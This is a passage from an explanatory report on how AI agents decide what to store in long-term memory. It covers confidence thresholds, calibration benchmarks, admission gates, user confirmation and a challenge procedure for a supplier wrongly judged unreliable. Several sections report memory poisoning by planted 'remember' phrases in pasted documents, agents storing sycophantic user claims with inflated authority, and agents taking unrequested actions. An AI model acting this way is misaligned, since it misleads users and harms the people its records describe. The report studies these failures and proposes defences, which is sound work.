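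|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording meant to shape future behaviour | 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Contact or firm new to the company | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Conflict with an existing record | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Payment, supplier or security information | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | | 80 | 20 | 90 |

Source reputation is a fifth sign, but it has no fixed number of points. Faizan's sample record for the travel provider totals 70 points, so the points are probably only illustrative. He gives no measured detection rates.

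Brandt's honest request gets the highest total, which is acceptable because a company should confirm a change of bank details anyway. The weakness is the low total for the verdict on Brandt. The total is based on signs that an outsider tried to influence the agent, and the verdict has none because it was the agent's own mistake.

A scorer that checks a memory's wording needs the original text, because consolidation can remove the phrases it looks for. For example, a page may contain "for future travel tasks, remember that", but consolidation may keep only "ABC Travel Support is the official emergency booking provider". Faizan suggests a second check at retrieval, which could catch records that have become suspicious or outdated since the agent stored them.

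### Genuine sources and false records

A record can have a real, honest and accurately quoted source and still be false or misleading. The source may be mistaken, as when a warehouse colleague mishears a phone call. It may be out of date, like last year's price list. Or it may be accurate but incomplete, as when the logs for March give every date correctly but mislead readers who don't know there was a strike.

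Provenance shows what a claim depends on, but it can't make up for a fault in the source. This is why, in the feedback experiments by Chen and colleagues, marks showing a record's origin helped only when they accurately indicated which records were true. A second source can add evidence, as the staff directory did in Kwon's tests, if it is right and did not get its information from the first.

The arithmetic of combining sources shows how much depends on that condition. Zahn and Chana propose a formula for the confidence in a claim that several paths confirm:

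C = 1 − (1 − c₁) × (1 − c₂) × … × (1 − cₙ)

When several sources support a memory, the combined confidence is 1 − (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)…(1 − cₙ), where each c is the confidence that one source provides. Three sources at 0.9 give 1 − 0.1³ = 0.999. The formula is valid only if the sources' errors are independent. For example, a system might confirm a change of chief executive from its own history of updates, board records and financial filings. If all three repeat one company announcement, the confidence should stay at 0.9.

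If the agent's four November notes against Brandt each counted as a separate path with a confidence of 0.6, the formula would give a combined confidence of 1 − 0.4⁴, or about 0.97. Because the notes share one origin, their combined confidence should be at most 0.6. A system can avoid this error only if it has recorded which earlier notes the agent used for each new one. It can also use those records to find and withdraw the later notes if someone discovers that the first was wrong.

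With a complete chain of records linking the September recommendation to the March verdict and the three logs, the manager could see how weak the evidence against Brandt is and ask the shipping company what happened in March. The manager still could not tell from the records alone whether she is reliable.

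## Confidence thresholds and what they measure

Even with the full history of the verdict on Brandt, the purchasing agent has to decide whether to store it. Many memory systems base this decision on a number. They give each candidate record a confidence score and admit it if the score reaches a threshold, such as 0.7. But "confidence" can mean four different things, and the same record can score high on one and low on another. The figures in this table are invented:

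| Meaning of confidence | How a system gets the number | Possible value for "Brandt is unreliable" |
|---|---|---|
| Stated certainty | The model writes down how sure it is | 0.9, because all three orders came late |
| Agreement across samples | The system asks the model several times and counts matching answers | 1.0, because every attempt reads the same logs |
| Support in the source | A model or program compares the claim with the source text | 0.5, because the logs show late orders but no lasting habit |
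| Probability that the claim is true | Someone estimates it from how often similar claims turned out to be true | 0.3, because a port strike explains the delays |

A company cares about the fourth number, and the other three are only evidence for it. Ten matching answers show that the model is consistent, but it could have overlooked the strike in all ten. Strong support shows that the model read its source correctly, but the source could be wrong.

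### Deriving the threshold from costs

Let p be the probability that a record is true, b the benefit of storing it if it is true, and c the harm if it is false. Both are relative to leaving the record out, so rejecting it has a value of zero. The expected value of storing the record is

p × b − (1 − p) × c

Suppose a record has probability p of being true, and storing it brings a benefit b if it is true and does harm c if it is false. The expected net benefit of storing it is pb − (1 − p)c. This is positive when p is greater than c/(b + c), so that is the threshold. If the harm and the benefit are equal, the threshold is 0.5. If a false record does four times as much harm as a true one does good, the threshold is 0.8.

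The right threshold can be very low. Suppose the lesson "phone the supplier before accepting new bank details" would prevent a loss of €20,000 if it is right and cost €50 in needless calls if it is wrong. The threshold is 50/20,050, or about 0.25%, so the agent should store the lesson even if it is probably unnecessary. For the verdict on Brandt, suppose each use saves €10 of work if the verdict is true and costs €40 in higher prices if it is false, which makes the threshold 80%.

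If the agent uses the verdict ten times, the harm from a false verdict (c) rises from €40 to €400 and the benefit from a true one (b) rises from €10 to €100, so the threshold stays at 0.8. The threshold goes up only if the harm grows faster than the benefit, which is likely when the agent bases further notes on a false record. If each wrong use leaves a note that adds €10 to the cost of every later use, ten uses cost 40 + 50 + … + 130 = €850, and the threshold rises to 850/950, or about 0.89.

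### A second threshold when the agent acts

When the agent stores a record, it can't know every decision the record will affect. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies the cost rule again when the agent acts. In the paper's example, an agent has a customer's address from sixty days ago with a confidence of 0.72. That may be good enough for sending printed documents but not for sending something valuable.

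The agent can go ahead, check the address first or decline. Suppose 0.72 is the true probability that the address is right, declining costs €10, and a check costs €1 and gives the right answer 90% of the time. Under the paper's formula, the agent should go ahead if a wrong delivery would cost less than about €17, and check if it would cost between €17 and about €206. Above that, it should decline without checking, because even if the check confirmed the address, there would still be a 4% chance that it was wrong.

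The researchers tested this by keeping the memory and the action fixed and changing only the size of the possible loss. Their system checked the memory in none of the low-loss cases, 15.8% of the medium ones and 62.8% of the high ones. It never took a harmful action in the high-loss cases, while a version that ignored the loss took one in 64.2% of them.

Such caution can reduce how much the agent gets done. In ToolSandbox, a set of simulated phone tasks, the system let no harmful action through, but it approved an action in only 44% of cases. A simpler version on AppWorld reduced harmful actions from 19% to 8% of cases, but the agent's task success fell from 35.5% to 28.0%. The simulators count only the kinds of harm their designers included.

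### Does 0.9 mean 90%?

The cost rule works only if p is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of claims given a probability of 0.9 are true. If an agent stores 200 claims at 0.9 and only 140 are true, the real probability is 0.7, and a threshold of 0.8 admits claims that it should reject.

Researchers commonly measure this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into groups by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share that was correct:

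ECE = sum over groups of (share of all answers in the group) × |share correct − average confidence|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 0.9 confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 answers with 0.6 confidence, of which 60 are right. Its ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. A second measure, the Brier score, is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower values are better for both measures.

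A calibrated score can still be useless for deciding which records to store. If 80 of 100 candidate records are true and the model gives every one of them 0.8, its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but any threshold will admit either all of them or none. The score must also discriminate, which means that true records tend to score higher than false ones.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each, and had them state the probability that each answer was right. A selection of the results:

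| Who answered | Correct answers | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| One human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 (standard reasoning) | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.096 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

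Someone who guessed at random among the four options and always said 25% would have a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the models did worse. Flash-Lite nearly always gave a confidence of either about 25% or more than 80%, with little relation to whether it was right. Memory systems often use small, cheap models like this one to write records. The best models did about as well as the human volunteer, and newer models may do better. But multiple-choice questions have a fixed answer, so they are a poor test of judgments about a supplier.

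Training does not easily fix overconfidence. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three small open-weight models gave a confidence below 0.5 for fewer than 5% of their answers to mathematics problems. Training one of them, Qwen3-8B, with a reward for good calibration lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) but did not make it better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The trained model's success rate was 39.1% lower on a harder test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

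Another approach is to correct the model's confidence score using past cases. Wang and colleagues did this for the memories in their action tests, combining the recorded confidence with features such as a record's age and source. The ECE fell from 0.319 to 0.082. The correction requires many earlier records that someone has checked for accuracy. A company may have these for addresses, since wrong ones lead to returned parcels, but it will seldom have them for opinions about suppliers it has stopped using.

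Calibration alone also doesn't reduce errors. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can have a good calibration score and still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never changes what it does.

### Why one threshold does not suit every claim

Models are especially prone to going beyond the evidence when they describe people. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about an invented person and six tasks, such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the person's apartment. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, then judged each claim about the person. Depending on the model, it classed 35% to 49% of the claims as stereotypes or inventions, with GPT-5.5 at 38.5%. In a sample of 400 claims, a human annotator agreed with the judge 95% of the time on whether a claim went beyond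 the evidence.

These rates measure whether the source supported a claim, not whether the claim was true. The judge counted an unsupported claim as going too far even if it matched the person's hidden profile. The tasks also encouraged invention, since three facts about a software engineer who climbs are not enough to describe their apartment. The rate was 58% for the apartment task and 27% for the gift task.

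The models also audited their own claims. Qwen3-8B flagged 13% of its claims as going too far, while the judge flagged 49%. GPT-5.5 flagged 46%, more than the judge's 38.5%. Across the 12 models, those that reported fewer problems tended to have more, although with so few models this could be chance. The audit was more useful for comparing responses from the same model. Given one response with many unsupported claims and one with few, it ranked the two correctly 58% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. A threshold on self-reported confidence that works for one model may therefore fail after a switch to another.

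The meaning of a confidence score can also depend on the kind of claim. *When to Remember, When to Abstain* (Owolabi, Gupta and Wang, 2026) studies a system at Meta that builds a memory of a user from existing content. The system extracted 4,715 candidate claims, each with a confidence score, from material for 100 invented people. For most kinds of claims, the source supported 96.2% of them, but it supported only 77.9% of claims about what a person values or believes. For example, someone may enjoy an activity without holding the principle that the model infers from it.

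The researchers compared one threshold for all claims with a threshold that applied only to claims about values:

| Rule | Stored claims with support | Candidates stored | Source facts covered (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store everything | 92.2% | 100% | 85.3% |
| One threshold for all claims | 93.8% | 81.8% | 70.3% |
| Threshold for values only | 96.0% | 80.3% | 83.3% |

Both thresholds rejected about a fifth of the candidates. The single threshold discarded many well-supported facts, while the targeted one mostly removed claims from the category with the most errors. The size of the benefit is uncertain because models judged whether the claims were supported. On the same 194 claims about values, Gemini 2.5 Pro found support for 84% and GPT-5 for 62%. Both found less support for these claims than for others, so the difference between the categories is more reliable than the exact rates.

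Raising a confidence threshold can lower the average quality of the stored records. *HepUKE* (2026) describes an agent for particle physics that saves programs it has written to a library. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 reduced the number of saved programs from 191 to 39 and their average quality from 0.93 to 0.89. Some of the programs with the highest confidence were of low quality, so adding an upper limit gave better results. Before choosing a threshold, a developer needs to check that records with higher confidence scores are better.

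### ConsistencyGate: scoring support in the source

Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, propose a gate that uses the third meaning of confidence. It works in four steps:

1. A model extracts a candidate fact from a conversation or document.
2. The gate shows a model the fact and the source text, and asks how strongly the text supports the fact. A score of 0 means no support or a contradiction, 0.5 means partial support, and 1 means full and direct support.
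3. The gate repeats the question until it has five scores.
4. It admits the fact if the average is at least 0.7.

ConsistencyGate averages repeated scores for a fact, so despite its name it mainly measures support rather than agreement. It would admit a fact scored 1.0, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, which average 0.72, but reject one scored 0.3 all five times, even though those scores agree perfectly. In its developers' tests, asking ten times instead of once raised the share of admitted facts that were correct by at most 1.3 percentage points.

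Zhang and Li built three benchmarks in which half of the candidate facts were false. MemContam uses five short texts, such as a recipe and a library record, with 1,000 correct and 1,000 false facts. LoCoMo-Contam has 50 pairs of true and false facts from long conversations, and MSC-Contam has 41 pairs about people's backgrounds. In these two, each false fact changes one detail, such as the country someone moved from. The table shows the contamination rate after the gate, followed by the share of true facts it admitted:

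| Model used by the gate | MemContam | LoCoMo-Contam | MSC-Contam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.2%, 100% | 34.1%, 58% | 36.7%, 93% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.4%, 100% | 18.9%, 60% | 26.9%, 93% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.0%, 100% | 29.7%, 52% | 40.0%, 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.2%, 100% | 19.0%, 68% | 32.1%, 93% |

Gemma and Scout used a threshold that rises from 0.4 to 0.8 as the memory fills. With the fixed threshold of 0.7, contamination on MemContam was 1.6% for Gemma and 0.3% for Scout. A gate that admitted facts at random left contamination between 47.7% and 49.3% on the three benchmarks, so the improvement did not come simply from storing less.

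The MemContam results are close to a best case, as Zhang and Li acknowledge. The texts are short and clear, and some of the false facts end with the words "which is incorrect". On the real conversations, the gate did worse on facts that people only implied or spread over several messages. For example, it scored the correct fact that Calvin went to a car show with his dad 0. Because pottery was one of several hobbies in Melanie's records, it also admitted "Melanie is into pottery", which the benchmark counts as false.

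Another version prompts for a yes or no and uses the probabilities the model assigns to the two words. It needs only one call and is 12 to 14 times faster. With Qwen2.5, it reduced contamination to zero on MemContam but left 40.0% on LoCoMo-Contam, compared with 34.1% for the five-score version.

Cleaner memory led to better answers on MemContam, where the word-overlap score for Qwen2.5 rose from 0.474 to 0.840. The score barely changed on the other two benchmarks (from 0.227 to 0.230 and from 0.338 to 0.356), because the researchers had already put the correct facts in memory. On the original LoCoMo conversations, which had no planted errors, the gate lowered the score from 0.271 to 0.267 for Qwen2.5 and from 0.239 to 0.202 for Scout.

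Storing the correct facts beforehand also made the gate's task easier. In the two conversation tests, it compared each new claim with related records in memory, and the right answer was already among them. A working agent often has no such record. If its records are wrong, the gate will favour the error, as the consistency gate did in the feedback experiments by Chen and colleagues.

### The same gate in a cleaner store

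Half of the candidates in these benchmarks are false, which is probably far more than in ordinary use. Estimating how the gate would do elsewhere requires its false-acceptance rate, the share of false facts that it admits. With Qwen2.5 on LoCoMo-Contam, the gate admitted 58% of the 50 true facts, which is 29. Contamination was 34.1%, so it must also have admitted 15 of the 50 false facts, making 15 of the 44 admitted facts false. Its false-acceptance rate was therefore about 30%. With so few facts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 44%.

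Now suppose an agent produces 1,000 candidates, of which 5% are false:

| | True | False | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gate | 950 | 50 | 5.0% |
| Admitted by the gate | 551 | 15 | 2.7% |
| Rejected by the gate | 399 | 35 | |

This result is calculated, not measured, and assumes that both rates would stay the same with different material. The gate would nearly halve contamination but lose 42% of the true facts. It would reject about 11 true facts for every false one, whereas in the benchmark it rejected more false facts than true ones.

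By the cost rule, this gate would be worthwhile only if a false record did more than about 11 times as much harm as a true one did good. That could be true of bank details, but hardly of a customer's taste in food. On MSC-Contam, the same model admitted more true facts (38 of 41) but also more false ones (22 of 41, or 54%). At those rates, it would stop about 23 of the 50 false candidates and lose about 70 true ones, so the gate would be worthwhile if a false record did about three times as much harm as a true one did good. The best gate therefore depends on how many candidates are false and how much harm the errors do, and a benchmark can't determine either for a particular company.

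### A-MAC: adding confidence to other scores

A-MAC, the gate by Zhang and colleagues at the software company Workday, combines confidence with four other factors:

S = w₁ × utility + w₂ × confidence + w₃ × novelty + w₄ × recency + w₅ × type

Each factor lies between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. A model estimates utility, which is how useful the record might be later. A-MAC calculates novelty the same way as Zahn and Chana's gate. The recency score halves about every 69 hours after someone mentions the information. The type score favours lasting information, such as preferences, over passing moods. A-MAC admits a record if S reaches a threshold, and 0.55 worked best in the researchers' tests.

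Confidence here means word overlap. The system scores each record with ROUGE-L, a measure based on the longest sequence of words that the record shares, in the same order, with an earlier message. Suppose the source is "three orders from Brandt arrived late". The false record "three orders from Brandt arrived early" shares five of six words and scores 0.83. The accurate paraphrase "Brandt missed three deadlines" scores 0.20.

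The researchers chose the weights and the threshold to maximise the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of admitted records that were worth storing) and recall (the share of records worth storing that the gate admitted). On conversations from LoCoMo, A-MAC reached an F1 of 0.583, with 41.7% precision and 97.2% recall. The best earlier method, A-mem, reached an F1 of 0.541, with 37.1% precision and 100% recall, and took longer per record.

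A "deserving" record here is one worth keeping for later tasks, so 41.7% precision doesn't mean that 58.3% of the admitted records were false. The gate also rejected little. In the threshold tests, admitting everything gave 36.0% precision, and the best threshold raised this only to 41.0%. At 0.70, precision was 38.1% and the gate missed more than half of the deserving records. The paper's F1 scores of 0.482 for personal conversations and 0.338 for professional ones are hard to reconcile with its overall score of 0.583, because a combined F1 must lie between those of its parts.

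To see which factors mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time:

| Factor removed | Fall in F1 |
|---|---|
| Type | 0.107 |
| Novelty | 0.028 |
| Utility | 0.023 |
| Confidence | 0.015 |
| Recency | 0.013 |

So the kind of information mattered most, and whether the source supported it hardly mattered. This is unsurprising, since the labels favor useful records and a made-up detail can look very useful.

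Adding the factors together allows a good score on one to make up for a bad score on another. Suppose the purchasing agent invents the record "Brandt wants payment in advance". Nothing in the conversation supports this, so confidence is 0. But the record would be useful (0.9), new (0.9), recent (1.0) and of a lasting type (0.9). With equal weights of 0.2, its score is

0.2 × (0.9 + 0 + 0.9 + 1.0 + 0.9) = 0.74

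This score easily passes the threshold of 0.55. The weights are illustrative, and A-MAC learns its own. But a record with no support can score up to 1 − w₂, where w₂ is the weight on confidence, so the threshold is guaranteed to reject it only if w₂ is above 0.45.

The untrained version of *CALM* (2026), a gate that filters records when the agent retrieves them, has the same weakness. It weights relevance, validity, fit with the query and absence of risk at one quarter each, so a record with no validity can still score 0.75.

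If a record is worth storing only when its source supports it, the system should check for support first and reject any record that fails, whatever its other scores. It can then use the remaining factors to choose among the supported records. Word overlap would be a poor measure of support because it would reject accurate paraphrases and admit false records that differ from the source by one word. A model that compares meanings, as in ConsistencyGate, is better suited.

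### Wrong sources and sound inferences

Neither gate tests whether the source is right, so the source's authority needs a separate check. ConsistencyGate instructs the model not to use outside knowledge, so a fact copied correctly from an outdated price list should score close to 1. A-MAC would also give it a high confidence score if the wording matched.

Neither gate tests whether an inference that goes beyond the source is sound. ConsistencyGate gives a full score only to claims the source directly supports, so it might reject both "loves Thai food", based on eight weekly orders of pad thai, and "Brandt is unreliable", based on three late deliveries, even though only the first is probably true. Lowering the threshold could let both in.

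Owolabi and colleagues gave their judge instructions that come closer to testing inferences. The judge could accept an unstated preference or trait if roughly two or more independent signals supported it. The eight orders would probably pass, since the customer made a separate choice each Friday. The three late deliveries might pass too, because the order logs do not show that they had a single cause.

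## Human confirmation and the right to challenge a memory

A gate that compares a record with its source can't detect a port strike that the source doesn't mention, but a person might know about it. In confirmation, the agent shows its user a proposed record to approve, change or reject before it is stored. A challenge happens later, when someone disputes a record that the agent already uses. The purchasing manager could have rejected the record "Brandt is unreliable" in March. Brandt has the most reason to challenge it now, but she doesn't use the system and doesn't know that the record exists.

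### What a confirmation shows

A user who approves a record may mean any of three things:

| What the user means | What it is good evidence for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "I said that" | The wording of a report | A warehouse colleague confirms having written that Brandt needs three weeks' notice |
| "I want you to remember it" | A preference or an instruction | The head of purchasing wants at least three quotes for every order |
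| "I know it is true" | A fact the user has seen or checked | The warehouse manager was there when the March deliveries arrived |

A single "Save" button doesn't show whether the user only wants the agent to remember something or has also checked that it's true. For a preference, wanting it remembered is enough, because nobody knows the user's preferences better. The manager's approval of the verdict on Brandt adds evidence only if the manager knows about the deliveries from something other than the agent's summary. The system should therefore store the kind of approval with the record, for example "the manager asked the agent to remember this, but nobody has checked it".

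A request to remember something may not come from the user. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) audited five commercial assistants with invented users. In some conversations, the user pasted in a document or email that contained a phrase such as "remember" and then asked for help with an ordinary task. Compared with conversations without such phrases, Copilot stored 25% more personal details, Claude 15% more and Gemini 10% more.

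ChatGPT saves most memories without being asked. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 updates to ChatGPT's memory and found that users had asked for 4.64% of them.

### Agreement between user and agent

Language models tend to agree with their users whether or not the users are right, which researchers call sycophancy. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when an agent also stores the user's claim. Its benchmark, PASB, has 1,600 tasks, made from 100 claims that a user phrases in four ways and introduces at four paces. In one task, the user insists that throwing belongings away is never correct and recommends a method called "Sentimental Archiving".

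After five turns, the experimenters cleared the conversation and opened a new session with three neutral questions, such as a request for a guide to tidying a cluttered room. Only the agent's own notes carried over. The current version of the study covers sixteen models and two agent frameworks, OpenClaw and Hermes-Agent.

Averaged over four measures, the agent's later answers relied on the claim 68.1% of the time when it had saved the claim and 35.6% of the time when it had not. The second rate is above zero because the questions alone sometimes led the model to the same view. The blog post *AI Memory Benchmarks Favor Recall, but Products Need Precision* points out that the agents chose what to save, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. A comparison within the same tasks still showed a gap of 28.4 percentage points, which makes it less likely that harder tasks explain the difference,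 although this was not a randomised test.

The user's phrasing strongly affected what the agent stored. Hermes-Agent saved 23% of claims phrased as personal opinions but 74% of the same claims phrased as a note the user had signed. In 38.8% of runs across both frameworks, the saved memory gave the claim more authority than the user had given it, for instance by turning an opinion into a settled preference or a fact.

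In four model families, the latest generation saved the claim in 10% to 30% of runs, compared with 18% to 62% for earlier generations. A saved claim still raised the latest generation's failure rate from 16.8% to 40.8%. These rates depend on another model's scores, which were within one point of a human's on a five-point scale for 88% of answers in a sample of 50 tasks. Half of the tasks also use the top comment on an online advice forum as the correct view, a weak standard of truth.

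Asking the user to confirm such notes probably wouldn't have removed many of them. The person who recommended Sentimental Archiving would presumably approve a note recommending it. The user and the agent would then both support the note without any evidence that keeping everything works.

The same thing could happen at the purchasing company. Suppose the manager remarks in frustration that Brandt is always late, and the agent agrees and stores the remark as a conclusion. In September, the manager reads the note, mistakes it for the agent's own analysis and confirms it, although its only basis is the manager's earlier remark.

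### What a useful request contains

A request to confirm a memory should show what the agent will store and what will follow from it. For the March deliveries, it might contain the following:

| Part of the request | Content |
|---|---|
| Exact wording | "Three orders from Brandt in March arrived late. Nobody has checked the cause." |
| Evidence | The three order logs, with promised and actual dates |
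| Scope | Comparing delivery times for packaging, not price or quality |
| Duration | Until Brandt's next delivery, and no longer than six months |
| Consequence | Brandt will rank lower when an order is urgent |
| Record it replaces | None |

The consequence is the hardest part for the manager to guess. Someone who sees only "Save note about Brandt?" has no reason to expect that the note could lead to her losing orders six months later. Existing approval prompts for agents' actions have the same fault. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) concludes that prompts without context leave users essentially guessing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reviewed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them. One prompt showed a short, routine-looking command that ran a script whose contents the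 user couldn't see.

The last row matters when the new record contradicts an old one. People interviewed for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) wanted to know which memory an update had replaced, and some wanted a warning when two memories conflicted.

The user also needs more choices than yes and no. The manager should be able to narrow the wording, add the port strike, or choose "remember this, but I haven't checked it".

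### Approval fatigue

People can approve even a well-designed request automatically. The evidence comes from people approving an agent's actions rather than its memories. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved commands while working on coding tasks. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

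Anthropic published these figures to support a product that replaces most such prompts with an automatic check. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. But even early in a session, about five in six approved the dangerous command. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, so asking for approval less often would not be enough.

People may examine some requests more closely than others. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of requests for a single permission. The difference could also be because plans need changing more often than routine commands do.

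*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and the number of comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenths. Approval of code written by people in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. An improvement in the agents' code would justify some of the change, but the researchers had no measure of whether it had improved.

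Rules set in advance lead to fewer prompts, but they don't necessarily make people more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

One group decided on every action. A second group first set rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the second group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules. When the agent asked about the seven unrequested actions, the second group approved them 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% for the first group.

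That comparison is imprecise, because Yan did not assign all participants at random and the two groups saw different sets of prompts. Some approvals were also reasonable. For example, everyone in the rules group who was asked about phoning the airport to confirm the flight approved it. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that someone who asks for a say will use it carefully.

Past approvals are also poor evidence of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving. If a manager has approved 50 notes about suppliers, the agent should not take this as permission to store the next one without asking.

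### Which records deserve a request

The agent described earlier stores 2,000 conclusions a year, 40 of them wrong. Asking the manager to confirm them all would mean about eight requests every working day. If the manager caught errors only as often as Anthropic's testers did late in a session, they would catch two of the 40. If only one conclusion in twenty could cause someone to lose money, work or access, the manager could confirm just those, about two a week, and would have time to phone the warehouse about each one.

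Ignoring the cost of wrongly rejecting true records, a request is worthwhile if

chance the record is false × chance the person notices × harm if the agent stores it > cost of asking

Suppose the verdict on Brandt has a 70% chance of being false, the manager would notice the error 17% of the time, and using a false verdict ten times would cost €400. The request is then worth 0.7 × 0.17 × 400, or about €48, far more than a few minutes of the manager's time. For a note on how someone likes their reports formatted, with a 2% chance of error and €10 of harm, the request is worth about 3 cents, so the agent can store the note without asking and let the user correct it later.

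The formula also shows that it matters who is asked. If the manager knows only what is in the agent's logs, the chance of noticing the error is close to zero and the request is almost useless. A colleague in the warehouse who remembers the strike would be better to ask.

### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store and show

The major consumer assistants mostly store first and let users correct the result. The table compares their developers' descriptions.

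| Product and date | What it learns automatically | What users can view and edit | Notice or approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, October 2026 | Saved memories it considers useful, and a summary based on chats, files and connected apps | Saved memories, where available, and a summary that omits some details | Sources may appear below an answer |
| Claude, August 2026 | Context from chats and tasks, with sensitive topics only if the user opts in | Stored items, arranged by topic | A notice when it saves something on a sensitive topic |
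| Gemini, August 2025 and undated help pages | Personalisation from past chats | Information the user asked it to save, and past chats | It tries to show which connected information it used |

OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* distinguishes saved memories from what the system infers. Saved memories are items that the user asked ChatGPT to remember or that ChatGPT selected as useful, and the user can delete them individually. Users can also correct the summary of their inferred profile, but OpenAI says the summary may omit less relevant or unsuitable details. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to something less often but does not delete the source. OpenAI describes no step in which the user approves an inferred memory before ChatGPT uses it.

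Anthropic comes closer to asking users to confirm memories on sensitive topics. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, memory is on by default on the Free, Pro and Max plans. Users who allow Claude to remember sensitive topics see a notice each time it saves something on one. This gives them a chance to object, though not before the memory is saved. Claude does not store some information, including criminal history and immigration status. Techzine's *Claude Cowork and Claude Chat now share the same memory* reports that users can view, edit or delete what Claude has stored.

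Google lets Gemini users add, edit and delete individual saved items, according to *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. A separate setting lets Gemini learn from past chats, and it was on by default when Google announced it in *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features*. Google says that Gemini "will try to" refer to the information it used from connected apps so that the user can verify it.

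An inferred profile is harder to challenge than a saved item. The user can correct a sentence in it, but the system may draw the same inference again from the same chats. In a complaint on OpenAI's forum, *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one user wanted a way to lock the exact wording of a memory so that the system could not rewrite or merge it.

Users may also not see everything an assistant remembers about them. In the audit by Jarin and colleagues, the memory visible to users contained on average about 20% fewer personal details than the assistants had stored. The researchers inferred what was stored mainly from the assistants' answers, and they used only two invented people. They ran the tests in June and July 2026, before Claude's August changes.

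### A procedure for challenging a record

All of these controls belong to the person who has the account. Brandt has no account with the purchasing company's agent, so she would need a procedure that is open to outsiders. It would have six steps:

1. Notice: the company tells her that a stored assessment counted against her.
2. Access: she receives the exact wording, the evidence and a list of the decisions it affected.
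3. Suspension: the agent stops using the record while the dispute lasts.
4. Review: someone other than the model that wrote the record examines it.
5. Reasoned result: the company keeps, changes or withdraws the record and tells her why.
6. Notice to recipients: the company tells everyone who received the record about the result.

While the record is suspended, the software should keep it out of the agent's search results. In Kwon's tests, agents often acted on a false record even when a tag marked it as unverified. The company also has to suspend the September note and any others derived from the record, or the agent will still get the verdict from them.

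A supplier who really is unreliable could dispute every bad record and win orders while those records are suspended. The company could limit this by setting a short deadline for the review and suspending only the conclusion. The agent could then still read that three orders in March arrived late, which Brandt would not deny, but it could not read that she is unreliable. If the record warns of fraud, a person could decide on payments until the review is over.

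The reviewer needs to be able to gather new evidence, which a second model with only the order logs could not do. A person with the authority to phone the shipping company could find out about the strike. The reviewer should not be the manager who turned Brandt down in September, because admitting the error would mean admitting that the decision was wrong.

Telling the agent in conversation that a record is wrong does not reliably correct it. Mao and colleagues tested this with one model, MiniMax-M3, on questions in the same subject area as the original claim. In Hermes-Agent, later answers relied on the claim 36.3% of the time without any correction. The rate fell to 33.6% when the user took the claim back in conversation and to 30.3% when the user asked the agent to correct or delete the stored note. After two turns of requests to correct or delete the note, about three quarters of the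 saved claims were still in the agent's notes. The person who challenged the record should therefore see the changed record, not just the agent's assurance that it was changed.

### What European law gives the person described

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers several of these steps. It protects people rather than companies, but Brandt is a sole trader, so information about her business is usually also information about her. A record about a large packaging firm might fall outside the law.

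| Article | What it requires | What it could do for Brandt |
|---|---|---|
| 5(1)(d) | Personal data must be accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and the company must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data | The company has this duty even if she never complains |
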